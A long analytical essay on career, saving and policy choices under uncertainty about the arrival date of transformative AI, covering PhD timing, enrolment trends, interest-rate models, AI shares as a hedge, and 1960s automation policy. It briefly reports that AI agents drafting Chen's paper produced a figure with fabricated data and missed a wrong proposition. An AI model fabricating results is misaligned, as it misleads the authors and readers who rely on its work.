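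Those projections are a weak measure of what AI will do. The difference between them also reflects everything else that changed, such as the recovery from the pandemic. They also forecast employment, which already depends on how many people train, so using them to measure demand partly counts the training response twice. If the projections underestimate AI's effects, wages should change more than Palazzo finds.

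The model includes no singularity or arrival date, and every path in it leads to a full working life. All training takes one period, so a surgeon trains for no longer than a cook. A singularity could also affect every occupation at once, leaving people with no safe path to move to. The model is more useful for choosing between subjects than for deciding how long to study. In the calibration, a path with a risk premium ten points above average loses about 6% of its workers and pays those who remain about 2% more. That is a small reward for the risk, and it goes to people who can cope with a bad outcome.

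### Earning more now

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *Why you should work much harder RIGHT NOW* (2026) that you should work harder now whether AI lowers or raises the value of your skills. If strong AI is going to lower it, your wage is higher now than it will be later, so you should do more of your life's work now. If AI might raise it, you should start learning AI skills immediately, and the extra money could buy capital and land. A reader gave the example of the best carriage maker in Belgium when the car was invented, who could take as many orders as possible or get a car and learn to repair it.

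Cowen limits the first half of the argument to jobs where more effort brings more pay. Within that limit it is sound, and it applies best to people with a valuable skill that AI threatens, such as a well-paid freelance translator. The 20-year-old doesn't have much skill to earn from yet, and her current wage is the lowest she expects to earn in most futures, so for her the argument mainly favours learning. The two halves also compete for time, since hours spent on overtime can't be used to learn new skills. Someone who expects a singularity to make everyone rich also has a reason to work less, because a little extra money saved now would hardly matter.

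This advice depends on the belief that pay will fall within a few years, because a person can keep up a 60-hour week for two years but probably not for thirty. It doesn't require a singularity, and Cowen doesn't expect one soon. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen compares AI with electricity, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. He thinks the economy will take more than a year or two to absorb strong AI, but less than the 40 years it took to absorb electricity.

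On that view, people have time to move into work that AI makes more valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Seven ways to avoid losing your job to AI* (2026) suggests jobs running experiments and gathering data. AI will produce far more ideas for drugs, batteries and teaching methods than anyone has tested, and Tyler Cowen expects that robots won't be able to do most of the testing for some time.

### Doctorates and other long training

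Jad Tarifi, a former Google executive, thinks long training is already a mistake. He says law and medical degrees take so long that AI will catch up before students graduate, and that people who start a PhD are throwing away years of their lives (Fore, 2025, *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*).

For law and medicine, this would require both fast progress in AI and clients, hospitals and regulators willing to let AI do the whole job. Todd told Qureshi that people have long predicted AI would replace radiologists because it reads images well, yet their employment has risen and their average pay in the US is around $500,000. Reading images takes only about a third of their time. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* adds that doctors and lawyers control their own professional certification and can lobby to keep AI out. A medical student could therefore be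 right to continue even if she expects AI to know more medicine than she does by the time she qualifies.

Research doctorates have less protection of that kind, and the dispute about them is older. Lawsen (2023) wrote *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* in response to people who saw a median AGI forecast of July 2027 and concluded that a six-year PhD was pointless. The same forecast gave a 41% chance that AGI would come after January 2029, six years away at the time, and a 9% chance that the threshold had already been met. Even if work after AGI were worthless, a six-year delay would keep 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value, so a PhD that more than doubled someone's impact would still be worth doing.

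Lawsen also objects to treating a PhD as pure delay. Doctoral students do research, and some produce important work in their second year. People who skip the PhD also spend their first years in a job learning the basics. Lawsen thinks that for many people, how well a particular PhD suits them matters more than any plausible change in the forecast.

One commenter replied that this understates the urgency for AI safety. The commenter estimated that if the field grows by 10–20% a year, a year of work now counts for three to ten times as much as a year of work a decade later. Compounding those growth rates gives roughly 2.6 to 6 times. The commenter added that some research has to happen in sequence, like the storeys of Ord's skyscraper. Lawsen answered that early work suffers from what Ord calls nearsightedness, and that a PhD mostly replaces a person's least productive years. It's also easier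 to leave a PhD than to enter one, which favours starting if the forecasts might change.

*Why you shouldn’t do a PhD*, written by someone who left a German doctoral programme in AI safety, lists short timelines as only one of many objections. A PhD takes three to seven years, and students often wait months to learn whether a project worked. Universities have little computing power, and many papers never influence anyone. Employers in machine learning care more about good work than about degrees. The leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, who study how AI models work internally, have no graduate degree. But the essay concedes that a PhD place is often easier to get than a job in AI safety, and that choosing one's own projects builds judgement. A reader added that a PhD is the easiest research funding to get for people who don't already have one.

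Most of this disagreement is about what the person would do instead of a PhD. Someone with an offer from a good research team has little reason to turn it down for a doctorate, even if AGI is 30 years away. Someone whose alternative is studying alone without pay should probably take the PhD even if the median forecast for AGI is 2030, and should be ready to leave early. Lawsen agrees that it looks like a mistake to start a PhD without first checking whether it is necessary. The date of AGI decides only the cases between these two, where it matters a good deal. At a constant annual hazard rate of 5%, work done after a six-year programme keeps 74% of its expected value, compared with 38% at a rate of 15%.

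### Planning around the next few years

Some career advisers now tell people who want to influence AI to plan almost entirely around the next one to four years. They expect a few short periods to matter more than decades of steady work, much as the first months of Covid-19 did for people in public health. Nobody can predict when those periods will come, so they advise staying flexible and close to where decisions are made. They point out that many questions in AI policy are so new that a newcomer can become an expert on one within a year.

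This requires believing that most of a person's possible influence will fall before about 2030. That depends on leverage as well as probability, so a high chance of early arrival isn't enough. For someone protecting her own income, the threshold is the 74% calculated above. Todd's version is less absolute and doesn't require everyone to bet on the shortest timeline. He describes three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and says that the right one to plan for depends partly on career stage. A senior official has influence to use now, while a new graduate will have more in ten years than today.

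### Skills that transfer

80,000 Hours tries to give advice that works for most possible dates. It recommends skills that are hard for AI, that help people use AI, that produce things people want much more of, or that few others can learn. Its examples include managing people, getting things done in government, complex physical work and applying AI to real problems. It advises against long training periods and prefers jobs at small or growing organisations, where people pick up several of these skills at once.

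80,000 Hours concludes that people should take the same next steps whether automation ends up partial or full, since partial automation would come first either way. Its reasoning starts with bank tellers. After cash machines spread, the average US branch needed 13 tellers instead of 21. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for about two decades. It fell after 2008, as online banking took over much more of the job. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise and then fall in much the same way.

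Uncertainty about dates matters less for which skills to learn than for how long to spend on them. Learning to manage a small team at work takes months and costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing under nearly any date. A four-year course in management, like any other degree, depends on believing that there will be enough time to use it.

The list also depends on what AI stays bad at. In its 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours described long, messy projects as the best bet for what AI would struggle with most. At the time, AI could do software tasks that take a person about an hour. It now often completes ones that would take a skilled person a day or more. Work where customers want a human, or where the law requires someone to take responsibility, may stay valuable for longer because demand for it doesn't depend on AI being unable to do it. Todd talks about "riding the wave" of whatever is most valuable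 at the time, rather than finding a permanently safe occupation.

### What students and workers have done so far

Americans have changed what they study much more than whether they study. Public opinion of college has worsened, but *Americans may have soured on college* (Barshay, 2026) finds that enrolment has stayed steady. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published in late October, shows total enrolment up 0.2% from the year before.

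| US enrolment, fall 2026 | Change from fall 2025 |
|---|---|
| All undergraduates | +0.6% |
| Master's programmes | −3.7% |
| Doctoral programmes | −0.5% |
| Computing, four-year colleges | −12.4% |
| Computing, two-year colleges | −12.3% |
| Computing, graduate level | −10.4% |
| Health, four-year colleges | +6.2% |
| Health, two-year colleges | +4.3% |
| Health, graduate level | +2.0% |

Master's programmes shrank while doctorates barely changed. If many students feared that AI would arrive before they graduated, the longest programmes should have lost the most students. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions the cost of study and new limits on federal graduate loans, as well as uncertainty about AI in technology fields. Another factor is foreign students, whose numbers in US graduate programmes had already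 fallen by 4.3% in the spring, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring Enrollment* (2026).

Total enrollment changes slowly, though, because most students enrolled in earlier years. If a fifth of doctoral students are new, a 0.5% fall in the total could reflect a 2.5% fall among new students. For the same reason, the drop in new computing students could be considerably larger than 12%.

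The move away from computing is now well established. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* reports that enrolment in the field fell by 3.6% to 14.0% in fall 2025, depending on the type of institution, while total enrolment grew by 1.0%. Weak hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI is a plausible cause. But some students have only moved to related fields. Data science and data analytics, which became separate categories in the official statistics in 2020, had nearly 80,000 students by fall 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education*.

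These choices only partly fit Palazzo's model. It predicts growth in medical training and decline in computing, and both have happened. It also predicts that people will avoid engineering because its future is so uncertain, yet engineering gained 41,000 undergraduates in the spring, more than any field except health. Students may be reacting to news about particular jobs rather than to uncertainty in general.

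Evidence of a rush into manual trades is thin. In spring 2026, undergraduate certificate programmes grew by 10.2%, or 86,000 students, about as many as the far larger bachelor's programmes added, but many certificates have nothing to do with manual work. Community colleges, which teach many of the trades, grew by 3.1% that spring, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026), but by only 1.2% in fall 2025. *Fall 2025 enrollment data* attributes 38.4% of the colleges' increase that fall to high-school students taking college courses. College figures also exclude apprenticeships that employers run themselves, so they wouldn't show a shift into those.

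Older workers have not gone back to college in large numbers either. Enrolment fell slightly in fall 2026 among 18-year-olds and people aged 21 to 24. In other age groups, it held steady or grew more slowly than the year before.

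## Saving, investing and insuring against an unknown date

Savings are easier to redirect than a degree, but the same forecast date can justify opposite savings plans, depending on what a person expects to happen then. Someone who expects AI to make everybody rich or kill everybody in 2035 has little reason to save for 2040. But someone who expects to lose her wages in 2035 and then live another 50 years should save as much as she can.

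### Why the same date can raise or lower saving

Economists analyse this choice with the consumption-smoothing condition. A saver has the balance right when an extra dollar spent today is worth as much to her as a dollar saved and spent later:

$$u'(c_0) = \beta\,(1+r)\,(1-x)\,E[u'(c_1)]$$

Here $u'(c)$ is the value of an extra dollar to someone who spends $c$, and it falls as she gets richer. $\beta$ is the saver's patience, $r$ is the interest rate after inflation, $x$ is the chance that nobody survives to spend the money, and $E$ is an average over the futures in which she survives. Saving is less worthwhile if she expects to be richer, which lowers $u'(c_1)$, or if there is a risk of extinction, which raises $x$. It is more worthwhile if she expects to lose wages, which raises $u'(c_1)$.

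Suppose a worker's life has two periods of equal length and she earns 100 in the first. The interest rate is zero, she values both periods equally, and each doubling of her spending is worth the same to her.

| What she expects to earn in the second period | How much of the 100 she should save |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 300 | −100 (she borrows) |
| 20 | 40 |
| 300 or 20, with equal chances | 23 |
| The same, plus a 20% chance that nobody survives | 17 |

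In the fourth row her average future income rises to 160, yet she should save almost a quarter of her pay. Without savings, an extra dollar would be worth 15 times as much to her at an income of 20 as at an income of 300, so the bad outcome affects her decision much more than the good one. A worker who thinks she is as likely to become rich as poor can therefore still have good reason to save more.

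Some evidence suggests that people respond to the chance of dying early. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists who wrote about AI and interest rates in January 2023, cite studies from Malawi in which people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people faced a risk to themselves rather than to everyone, but the same reasoning applies to both kinds of risk.

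### What interest rates should have done

If most people expected either riches or extinction, they would save less and try to borrow more, which would push up real interest rates. Chow and colleagues express this with the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

where $\rho$ is how heavily people discount the future, including the risk of death, $g$ is the growth rate, and $\sigma$ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With $\rho$ at 1% and $\sigma$ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

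The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or the bond market was badly wrong. Anyone who believed the market was wrong could borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates.

That bet would have paid off. The 30-year real Treasury yield rose from a monthly average of 1.40% in December 2022 to 2.73% in May 2026, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. Over that time, an inflation-linked bond promising one payment after 30 years would have lost about a quarter of its real value. Ten-year real yields have since risen quickly, from 2.18% in June to 2.78% in October (FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*) and 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026)).

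Analysts disagree about how much of the recent rise in long-term interest rates is due to AI. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double their total for all of 2025. But the US government was also borrowing about $1.9 trillion. Krugman (2026), in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds*, guesses that the main cause is the AI investment boom, reinforced by the Iran war. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, blames the budget deficit, citing US data on saving and investment. Strategists at ING attribute about a fifth of the rise to AI, according to *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026).

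These explanations have different implications for a singularity's arrival. Heavy borrowing to build data centres raises interest rates even if nobody expects a singularity. Only growth expectations fit the argument of Chow and colleagues, and ING thinks these expectations account for most of AI's one-fifth share.

A rough calculation converts real interest rates into probabilities of arrival. Suppose arrival makes an extra dollar almost worthless, because everyone is either rich or dead. Investors then value a bond only for the futures without arrival, so each percentage point of annual hazard adds about one point to the real rate. If the whole rise of 1.3 points in the 30-year rate reflected this, and investors had ignored AI before, they would now see about a one-in-three chance of such an arrival within 30 years. If only a fifth of the rise reflected it, the chance would be about 8%.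 Ord's figures imply an average hazard of roughly 5.5% a year over the next decade, almost twice the entire 10-year real rate. So investors either expect a later or milder arrival than Ord does, or they don't expect it to make their own dollars worthless.

### Why rates could also fall

The second possibility has some support. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Chow and colleagues had predicted that rates would rise on such news.

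Andrews and Farboodi offer several explanations and can't choose among them. In their simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth or the perceived chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity. AI might also shift wealth towards people who own shares, leaving the households that buy safe bonds poorer and more eager to save. Or rich people who gain from AI might save most of the gain. Faster growth might also make government debt safer. Yields rose overall during the same three years, so other forces outweighed any effect of the releases.

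Caleb Maresca of New York University has modelled the first alternative. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Investors then require an expected return on shares over 20 percentage points higher than on safe bonds, up from 6. Wachter and Wachter infer expected growth from technology companies' investment and find smaller effects.

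| Model | Growth after AI | Safe real rate | Extra return on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, with growth known for certain | 30% | Rises from 3% to 31% | Unclear |
| Wachter and Wachter | About 7%, with large risks | Rises by about half a point | Rises by about 3 points |
| Maresca, 2026 | 11% | Falls to near zero | Rises from 6 to over 20 points |

Low interest rates are therefore weaker evidence against early arrival than they seemed in 2023. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). If AI makes the average bondholder poorer, those expectations might never show up in rates.

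Share prices are no easier to read. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that faster growth raises future dividends but also raises the rate at which investors discount them. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, the Ramsey rule makes the price of a share, as a multiple of its dividend, about

$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{1}{r-g} = \frac{1}{\rho + (\sigma-1)\,g}$$

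With $\sigma$ at 1, growth doesn't affect the multiple. With $\sigma$ at 2, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would cut the multiple from 33 to about 3. Someone who correctly predicts an AI boom could still lose money on shares when other investors come to expect it too.

### Maresca's saving race

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much income it gets from AI afterwards. Interest rates soar in this model but fall in the one Maresca published a year later.

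All households start out equally rich and share the same beliefs about dates, taken from Ajeya Cotra's forecasts or from Metaculus. Each year transformative AI may arrive, and it may never do so. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human work. The total amount of labour stays the same, but its income now goes to whoever controls the AI. A household with capital $k_i$ receives the share

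$$l_i = \frac{(k_i/K)^{\lambda}}{\int_0^1 (k_j/K)^{\lambda}\,dj}$$

where $K$ is average capital. If $\lambda$ is 0, every household gets an AI worker that exactly replaces its lost wages. If $\lambda$ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour. If it is 2, a household twice as rich as another gets four times as much.

Because nobody knows the date, a household that wants a large share has to stay rich in every year when arrival is possible. Each household saves more to get ahead of the others, but they all do it, so their shares stay equal and they have given up spending for no gain. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

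| One-year real interest rate at the start | Cotra's dates | Metaculus dates |
|---|---|---|
| No race ($\lambda = 0$) | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| AI labour in proportion to wealth ($\lambda = 1$) | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| Strong advantage for the rich ($\lambda = 4$) | 10.87% | 18.51% |

The Metaculus dates give higher rates because they put more probability on the next few years. Going from no race to a proportional one makes a huge difference, but giving the rich an even stronger advantage adds little.

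The rule for allotting AI income is the weakest part of the model. One problem is that it counts only capital, such as machines or shares in the firms that own them. Lending money earns no AI labour, so lenders demand a high interest rate to make up for what they forgo. If bonds also counted towards the share, the interest rate would equal the ordinary return on capital, which falls as people save more. People would still race to save, but this would lower interest rates instead of tripling them.

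The result also depends on how much people value getting richer when they are already rich. Maresca assumes that each doubling of spending is worth the same ($\sigma = 1$), so people keep wanting a share of an economy growing by 30% a year, however rich they get. With his parameter values, all future AI wages are worth roughly 99 years of today's wages to a household deciding how much to save. If $\sigma$ is 2, they are worth only about three years, and most of the reason to race disappears.

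Maresca acknowledges that the model also fixes the quantity of AI labour. In reality, people could build more data centres, and a household that was poor when the AI arrived could still invest afterwards, though it would have less to invest. The type of wealth would also matter, since a family whose money is in its house might get nothing. A government that taxed AI income and shared out the revenue would push $\lambda$ towards zero.

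Households in the model start by saving about 80% of output, which Maresca calls extreme. Households don't save like that today, and real interest rates are about 3%. But an individual can have a reason to save even if the race never starts. If wealth at arrival does bring a larger share of AI income, the best time to build it up is while others aren't competing.

### Chen's hedge

A household can't buy AI workers in advance, but it can buy shares in AI companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) studies whether those shares work as insurance against lost wages. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and a set of tests, and AI agents wrote most of the paper. In a preface he wrote himself, Chen says that one of the paper's three propositions is wrong as written.

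In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it. The household ends up with 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what it had before. With risk aversion of 4, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to consumption to the power of −4, and

$$0.75^{-4} \approx 3.2$$

so a dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after the singularity as before. An asset that pays well in that future is worth a lot even if the future is unlikely.

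AI shares fit that description. They pay 15% of all dividends before the singularity and 32% after it. Because the economy also grows, their dividends rise to 3.2 times the old level, while other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times. Investors bid up AI shares in advance.

| Chance of a singularity each year | Chance that it causes extinction | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares |
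|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A risk of extinction weakens the case for holding AI shares as insurance against a singularity, because insurance is useless if nobody survives to collect it. At a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares cost twice as much as others per dollar of dividends. If one singularity in five would kill everyone, AI shares cost 1.7 times as much.

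AI shares are an expensive hedge. In the 1% case without extinction, the model implies that they return about 3.8 percentage points less than other shares in every year without a singularity. Their extra payoff if one comes is worth only about 1.2 points a year on average. Buyers accept this for the same reason people buy fire insurance, which also costs more than it pays out on average. But a saver who buys AI shares at today's prices may be paying for insurance that other buyers have already made expensive.

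It is also incomplete. Much of the gain from a singularity would go to founders' stakes, private companies and firms that don't exist yet, which ordinary households can't buy. Most households also have too little money. In the 1% case, the price of an AI share rises to about 2.35 times its old level, so the 20-year-old's 40,000 dollars would become 94,000. To replace a wage of 25,000 dollars a year at a 3% return, she would need about 830,000 dollars after the singularity, and so some 355,000 dollars in AI shares before it.

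The incorrect proposition is that a household unable to insure itself may want to block AI development even when the total benefits are larger than the harm. Chen says this is true if there is no risk of extinction, but the paper includes that risk. The AI agents testing the paper missed the error, though the tests did catch a figure with fabricated data in earlier drafts. Neither problem affects the share prices, which follow from the model's equations. But those prices are only an illustration, because Chen chose the size of the singularity and of the household's loss, and the only comparison with real markets is that shares on the technology-heavy NASDAQ have risen faster than the wider market since 2015.

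### Whether capital will matter more after transformative AI

Maresca and Chen both assume that people who own capital keep it and receive what it earns. A long argument online centres on that assumption.

A blogger who writes as Rudolf L made the case for capital in December 2024. At present, people with money can buy labour but have trouble buying talent, because gifted people are scarce and have aims of their own. Rudolf L argued that once AI can replace gifted people, money will turn into results much more directly. People without money will then lose both their wages and their main source of influence, which is that others need their work. Rudolf L worried less about poverty than about a society in which whoever was rich at the time of the change stays on top.

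Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel extended the argument a year later in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Wages used to rise as the rich accumulated capital, which limited inequality. If machines can do everything, that limit disappears, and wealth goes to whoever saves the largest share of it and earns the best returns. Suppose two equally rich families earn 18% a year on their capital, the long-run rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations. If one reinvests 90% of its income and the other 50%, the first will be almost seven times as rich as the second after 30 years.

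Some critics attack the assumption that ownership will survive. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, compared human owners of capital to Europe's landed aristocrats, who kept much of their land but lost power to people who were better at running an industrial economy. Humans who own companies that only AI understands could lose power in the same way. Mowshowitz objected that Trammell and Patel describe a world in which AI does all the work, yet humans remain in control and everybody still respects property rights, whereas shares would be worthless if AIs took over.

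Other critics accept that capital will take most of the income but doubt that small savers need a large share. At 18% a year, 40,000 dollars becomes about 209,000 in ten years, and many goods might be far cheaper by then. On this view, people's wealth when the singularity arrives would determine their power and status, but nearly everyone with some savings could live well.

Savings make a large difference if wages collapse, private property survives and governments don't replace the lost income. They make little difference if a government pays everyone generously, and none if AI takes over or the state confiscates private wealth. A saver can't do much about those other outcomes, so it makes sense to prepare for the first, provided it is reasonably likely. This is a reason to own some assets when a singularity arrives, but a much weaker reason to sacrifice the next ten years to own twice as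 much.

### Insurance against losing work to machines

Shares are an indirect way to insure wages. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed doing it directly, with insurance that pays out if machines take most jobs. People could buy it while they still think the event is far off, without having to agree on a date.

The first obstacle is the price. Suppose a policy pays 250,000 dollars, ten years of the 20-year-old's wage in an ordinary job. If the chance of the event is 1% a year, a fair premium is 2,500 dollars a year. At 4.4%, the rate Ord's figures imply for the next five years, the premium is 11,000 dollars, or 44% of her pay. The people most convinced of early arrival would therefore find a policy least affordable if it were priced fairly by their own estimates, though they would consider one priced by sceptics a bargain.

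The second is who would pay. An insurer can cover house fires because only a few houses burn in any year, but here every customer would claim at once. Workers receive about 60% of national income, so replacing even half of their wages would take 30% of the country's income before the change every year. A company that had invested its premiums in ordinary bonds would go bankrupt immediately.

Among private parties, only those that get rich in the same event could honour such a contract, above all the owners of AI companies, chips, energy and land. They could sell the insurance and pledge their shares as security. But if they expected the event soon, they would charge a lot, and after the event they would have the motive and the means to fight the claims in court.

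A trust could avoid relying on anyone's promise by setting the assets aside in advance. For every 100 dollars of shares it buys, it issues two certificates. One entitles its holder to the shares if machines have taken most jobs by 2040, and the other if they haven't. If the first sells for 20 dollars, a worker with 5,000 dollars can buy a claim on 25,000 dollars of shares, which would probably be worth more if that happened. Retired people, who have no wages to lose, could buy the second certificate and get shares at a 20% discount if it didn't.

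The trust still needs courts that work after the event, and a definition of that event that nobody can dispute. One measure would be a fall in the share of adults in work, but ageing and recessions also lower that share. The certificates also don't help a translator who loses her job to ordinary automation in 2029, while most people still have theirs. She would need savings or unemployment benefits. If machines take most jobs in 2041, the worker gets nothing either.

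That leaves a government as the possible insurer, because it can tax the winners afterwards and doesn't need reserves. Chen gives an example in which total consumption grows tenfold but households' share of it shrinks so much that their own consumption halves. A 30% tax on AI owners' consumption would leave households with 3.5 times what they had before the singularity, even if more than a quarter of the revenue were wasted. The example assumes the government can still collect the tax from people who by then own nearly everything. Publicly funded capital accounts would avoid this problem by giving people their shares beforehand.

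### Comparing cash, shares and retirement accounts

The table below shows what 10,000 dollars might become after inflation if arrival comes in 3 years, in 15 years or not within 45. It is analysis, not financial advice, and it ignores income tax. Cash earns 1% a year, and broad shares, meaning a fund that owns a little of every listed company, earn 3%. The other assumptions follow Chen's 1% case, in which AI shares earn about three percentage points less than the whole market before arrival. At arrival, AI shares jump to 2.35 times their value and the whole market to 1.5 times. The retirement account holds broad shares, and its owner pays a 10% penalty if she withdraws the money early, which under US rules generally means before age 59½. In the last row, her employer adds 50 cents for every dollar she pays in.

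| 10,000 dollars in | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 15 years | No arrival in 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10,300 | 11,600 | 15,600 |
| Broad shares | 16,400 | 23,400 | 37,800 |
| AI shares | 23,500 | 23,500 | 10,000 |
| Retirement account | 14,800 | 21,000 | 37,800 |
| Retirement account with employer's contribution | 22,100 | 31,500 | 56,700 |

AI shares beat broad shares only if arrival comes within about 15 years. The largest regret from holding broad shares is about 7,100 dollars, the lowest of the first three rows, and moving a fifth of the money into AI shares cuts it to about 5,700. A broad fund already owns a good deal of AI. In Chen's example, AI companies start with 15% of dividends but make up about a quarter of the market's value. A worker who stands to lose her wages has reason to hold a larger share in AI than the broad fund does, because a dollar would be worth more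 to her after arrival than the table suggests. An employee of an AI company has reason to hold a smaller share, because she could lose both her job and the value of her shares in a crash.

Cash comes last or nearly last in every column, but the table leaves out how useful it is in an ordinary layoff, when share prices have often fallen too. A household should hold enough cash to cover a spell of unemployment before it considers the other options in the table. Cash also starts earning the new rate within weeks if interest rates jump.

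Long-term bonds don't have that advantage. An inflation-linked bond now yields nearly 3% a year, as much as the table assumes for shares. If real rates rise from 2.9% to 10% when the bond still has seven years to run, its market value falls by more than a third. If rates fall to near zero, as in Maresca's later model, it gains about 22%. Anyone who might need to sell the bond before it matures is therefore betting on which model is right.

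The table gives little support for stopping retirement contributions, as some people who expect a singularity do because they think they will be rich or dead before they retire. A worker who loses her job can usually withdraw the money, and the 10% penalty is small compared with the other differences. An employer's contribution more than covers the penalty if she has stayed long enough to keep that contribution. Without an employer's contribution, the account is a reasonable place only for money she doesn't expect to need in the next few years.

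Borrowing is the riskiest way to bet on transformative AI arriving soon. By the reasoning of Chow and colleagues, someone who expects riches or extinction should borrow now at a fixed rate and repay when money means little. If she loses her wages before then, she has nothing to repay the debt with. If transformative AI never arrives, she has to repay it out of an ordinary salary.

For a young worker, all of these choices involve small sums compared with her future pay. At a 5% hazard rate, the 20-year-old can expect about 17 more years of wages, or 425,000 dollars at 25,000 a year, while her savings are 40,000. Moving those savings from cash to AI shares would gain her about 53,000 dollars, roughly two years' pay, if AI arrived in three years. A 60-year-old with 400,000 dollars saved and five years left to work has few wages to insure, and the date matters to her mainly because it would affect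 the prices of things she already owns.

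## What governments can put in place before they know the date

A government can tax those who gain from automation, borrow in a crisis and insure people whom no private company would cover. Before it can pay anyone, it needs a law, funding and offices that can handle claims, which take months or years to set up. The United States made such preparations in the 1960s because it expected mass displacement of workers, which did not happen.

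### The automation alarm of the 1960s

US unemployment was 3.9% in 1947 and 5.7% in 1960, and after the recessions of the 1950s it never fell back to its earlier level. *MDTA*, a Labor Department history by Kremen, describes how Americans came to blame automation for part of the rise. Union leaders pointed to steel, where output was 3% below its 1959 level but employment was down 12%. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public by the middle of the decade. Economists disagreed about the cause. Some thought the unemployed lacked the skills employers now wanted, which training could fix. Others thought people and firms were spending too little, in which case trained workers would also struggle to find jobs.

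Congress first tried training, through the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, which offered up to 52 weeks of instruction to people who had lost work to automation. Mullin (2022) reports in *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training* that men mostly learned to be machinists, mechanics or welders, and women mostly learned clerical work. The Labor Department had to forecast which occupations would run short of workers so that the courses could prepare people for them.

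Then unemployment fell below 4%, and officials gradually turned the programme towards people who had trouble finding work even in a good job market. Congress replaced it in 1973 and has replaced its successors three times since. Spending on federal employment and training peaked at over 0.4% of GDP in the later 1970s and was about 0.1% in the decade before Mullin wrote. In 2017 the government ran 43 such programmes in nine agencies and spent $2,112 per unemployed worker on them.

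Evaluations of these programmes are mixed. Orley Ashenfelter and David Card estimated that the 1973 programme raised men's earnings by about $300 a year and women's by more, though the figure for men depended on how they modelled who chose to enrol. Mullin cites a 2003 survey by Robert LaLonde, who found that federal training consistently helped poor women find work but did little for poor young people. In 2016 Burt Barnow and Jeffrey Smith found that the programme begun in 1998 helped adults in general but left displaced workers worse off. The evidence for training is therefore weakest for displaced workers, the group Congress meant to help in 1962.

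In August 1964, Congress created a National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, with members from unions, companies and universities. Unemployment was then about 5.0%, and it had fallen to 3.8% when the commission reported 18 months later, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2014). In its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission accepted that technological change had sped up. Output per hour had grown by 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% before. But the commission concluded that while technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs, how many people were out of work and for how long depended on demand, which had grown too slowly to keep up with productivity and a growing labour force.

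The recent fall in unemployment supported that diagnosis, although the Vietnam War was also raising demand by then. The commission still recommended a floor under family incomes, public jobs for people no one else would hire, and a national computer system for matching workers to vacancies. According to *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022), President Nixon later tried to introduce a form of basic income, but the plan collapsed over concerns that it would target the money poorly.

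The 1960s show that a government can prepare for a future that doesn't come and still get some use from what it builds. They also show that it may not stay ready for its original purpose, because officials will reasonably use it for whatever problem they have. The commission's remedy of higher spending worked because firms needed people to meet the extra demand. It won't bring jobs back if machines can also do the extra work.

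### Anthropic's three tiers

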